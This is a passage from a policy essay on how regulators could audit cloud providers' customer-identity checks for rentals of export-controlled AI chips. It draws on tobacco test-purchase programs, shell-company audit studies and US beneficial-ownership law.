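Weighting by capacity makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1 ÷ (7 × 0.1² + 193 × 0.00155²), or about 14. The weighted estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 14 providers of equal size, and one unusual salesperson at a large cloud could move it by ten points. Researchers can reduce this problem by approaching different sales offices at the largest providers. They also need to know how many chips each provider has, but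 the directories mostly list what providers advertise.

Policymakers can't tell from even a good weighted average whether a particular order would succeed. If the 96 or so careless providers in the first market have at most 100 H100s free each, none could supply the 758 needed to pass the remote-access threshold, though nearly all could supply eight. Researchers should report, for each order size, how many providers offered chips without asking about the owner and had enough to fill the order. A buyer could combine several small rentals, but training a large model works best on chips wired together in one place.

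### What a first enquiry cannot show

An audit of first contact does not cover a provider's existing customers, the ones the February deadline concerns. A company may also change owners a year after it passes the check. And a provider can identify its customer correctly but still not know who uses the chips if that customer resells access to them.

Well-prepared buyers are even harder to study with audits. A provider may ask who owns the company and accept the name of a stand-in, and an audit would record that as a successful owner check. A front company with real staff, accounts and customers would look much like the established firm that serves as the placebo profile. Tobacco inspections have a similar limitation. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* points out that young people still find shops that will sell to them, or get cigarettes from older siblings and strangers.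 First-contact audits therefore mainly measure how much trouble an unprepared buyer would have, and the buyers in the reported rentals in Southeast Asia were generally better prepared.

Other kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Covert enquiries | What an unknown buyer has to provide | Later checks remain unseen |
| Inspection of customer files | What the provider recorded about real customers, old and new | A complete file may still contain false answers |
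| Whistleblowers | Deals in which staff knew who the real customer was | Reports depend on rewards and on fear of retaliation |
| Enforcement cases | Violations that the agency could prove or the firm admitted | Cases come from where the agency chose to look |

Inspecting files is by far the best way to judge a single provider. If 100 randomly chosen customer files all contain the required ownership record, the share of files without one is probably below 3 percent. Five covert approaches that reveal no failures rule out only a failure rate above 45 percent. Inspectors need legal access to the files, though, and licenses are one way to get it. BIS's January 2026 license terms require applicants to list remote users in certain countries, and an inspector could compare such a list with the provider's billing records. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap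 and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division of work, with KYC at the point of sale and audits and reviews of computing logs afterwards. They want a system that can halt dangerous training runs, but the division would also suit a more modest rule.

Covert tests can also make inspections more informative. A regulator that has run its own test purchases knows what the buyer told the provider. It can then look up that buyer in the provider's files and see whether staff recorded the answers, checked them or falsely recorded a check.

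Whistleblowers are the most likely source of information about deals in which everyone involved knows who the customer is. In 2025 two US senators proposed paying people who report violations of the chip controls. The number of reports would be a poor measure of compliance, since it would probably rise as soon as the rewards began. Enforcement figures are a poor measure too, because ten penalties in a year could result from widespread violations or from the agency hiring more investigators.

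A regulator should be most wary of relying on what firms say about themselves. *Surveillance of compliance with tobacco regulations in Örebro County, Sweden* surveyed shops after Sweden had banned test purchases, and all 213 shops that answered the question said they asked customers for identification. In the California survey, where testers visited the shops, about a fifth did not ask for it.

### Thirty years of test purchases

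The American Synar program is the best model for making covert testing a routine part of government. A 1992 law requires every state to ban tobacco sales to minors, send young testers to a random sample of shops each year, and keep the share of shops that sell to them at or below 20 percent. States that fail to comply risk losing part of a federal grant. The national average for that share fell from 40.1 percent in 1997 to 8.5 percent in 2011 and was 9.6 percent in 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*.

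Part of that fall may come from how the states ran their tests. GAO's *Synar Amendment Implementation* (2001) found that 43 states used 14- and 15-year-olds, whom shops are more likely to refuse. In Tennessee, testers of that age could buy tobacco 16 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for 16- and 17-year-olds. At those rates, a state that sent the younger group on nine visits in ten would report 19.5 percent and meet the federal target. A state with identical shops that sent the older group on nine visits in ten would report 47.5 percent. GAO also pointed out that the states collected the data themselves, while up to 40 percent of a grant depended on the result. This gave them a reason to report low rates, though GAO did not show that any state had cheated.

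In a more recent example, California's violation rate rose from 5.4 percent in 2018, when the testers were 15 or 16, to 17.9 percent in 2019, when they were 18 to 20. The minimum age had been 21 since 2016, so the older testers were still under age, but they looked more like legal customers. The rate reached 27.7 percent in 2022 and fell to 14.2 percent in 2025. Some of that fall may also be due to the change in testers, because the state added 16- and 17-year-olds in 2024. The state could have avoided the confusion by using both age groups in the same year.

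Testers' realism matters as much as their age. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reviewed experiments on how testers behave. In one, the odds of a sale were 5.7 times higher for young smokers who dressed and talked as they liked than for non-smokers following the standard script. In another, the odds were 5.5 times higher for testers who had already visited the shop four times to buy snacks. A stranger following a script may be just as unlike the buyers a compute regulator worries about, some of whom would spend months getting to know a salesperson.

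A single test is also an unreliable guide to how an individual shop behaves. Lee and colleagues describe a Colorado study in which 16.8 percent of shops failed a first test and 15.7 percent failed a second, but 25.3 percent failed at least one. If the same shops received both tests, these figures imply that more than half of those that failed the first passed the second.

The program's effect on smoking is less certain. DiFranza and colleagues (2009), in *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*, estimated that better compliance with the age limit between 1997 and 2003 predicted a 20.8 percent reduction in daily smoking among 15- and 16-year-olds. This is an association across states, and states that enforced the age limit may also have discouraged smoking in other ways, although the analysis controlled for several of them. Lee and colleagues describe the wider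 evidence as conflicting. A regulator of compute providers would face the same uncertainty, because an increase in owner checks would not by itself show that fewer covered companies are renting chips.

A similar program for compute could use one unchanging buyer profile to measure the trend and add other profiles for realism. An agency that isn't accountable for the results should run it and decide in advance whether a failed test can lead to a penalty. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025* describes the state's survey as a check on compliance and "not an enforcement activity". Separating the survey from enforcement reduces the incentive to hide bad results, but GAO cites research showing that penalties are what reduce tobacco sales to minors. A compute program could use one set of visits to measure the failure rate and a separate set to impose fines.

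### Learning to pass the test

If officials test providers every year, some providers will learn what a test looks like. They may notice that a two-month-old company asking for 64 H100s tends to be a government buyer, then question such companies carefully and treat other customers as before. Lee and colleagues found no research on how shops recognise tests, though they suspect that accompanying adults and unmarked police cars reveal some of them. Cloud providers rushed to patch clusters before SemiAnalysis's ratings, which suggests they would watch for tests at least as closely as shops do.

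Providers can learn from the audits in ways the regulator wants. A provider that can't tell tests from customers may start asking every new company who owns it. To check whether providers have only learned to recognize the test, the agency could introduce a buyer profile each year that no provider has seen before. If 80 percent of providers ask the familiar buyer about its owner and 45 percent ask the new one, much of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the test. The agency could also check the files of ordinary customers, where a real improvement should appear too.

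If an audit scores providers on whether they request a passport, a provider can also score well by collecting passports and never looking at them. Asking for identification isn't enough to prevent under-age tobacco sales, for example. *Identification Checks and Underage Sales of Tobacco Products in New Jersey, 2019-2022* (Kong, Hrywna and colleagues, 2025) reports that shops still sold to under-age testers in 15.3 percent of attempted purchases where they checked identification, but in only 3.2 percent of those where they scanned it electronically. An audit that ends when a compute provider asks for documents can't detect whether the provider examines them, so inspectors would have to check the provider's files.

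### What the shell-company studies changed

The shell-company studies were only part of the reason the United States passed a law on anonymous companies. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, as part of a defense bill. The researchers mainly gave an existing campaign a memorable finding, and campaigners often quoted it: only Kenya was an easier place than the United States to get an untraceable company. Senator Carl Levin had introduced a similar bill in 2008, before Sharman published his first study, and the FATF had criticised American practice in 2006. The Panama Papers brought the subject far more publicity in 2016 than the studies had.

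The act required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but it did not require the firms that sell companies to identify their customers, which was the behaviour the researchers had tested. In 2022 the House of Representatives approved the ENABLERS Act, which would have extended anti-money-laundering duties to these firms, but Congress dropped it from the final defense bill.

Companies began reporting in January 2024, and the Treasury expected about 32 million of them to file. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. The American shell companies that firms offered the researchers' invented consultants would now be exempt.

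Other countries changed their laws sooner, with no clear effect on the firms that sell companies. Findley and colleagues describe a "big bang" of reform in beneficial ownership law in 2012 and 2013, shortly after the first round of emails, yet firms did no better in the second round. The researchers call the two rounds at most a crude before-and-after comparison, and no group of countries served as a control. The second round also ended before American companies had to report anything. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment during the 15 months when the act covered domestic companies, so the act's effect on the firms that sell those companies is unknown.
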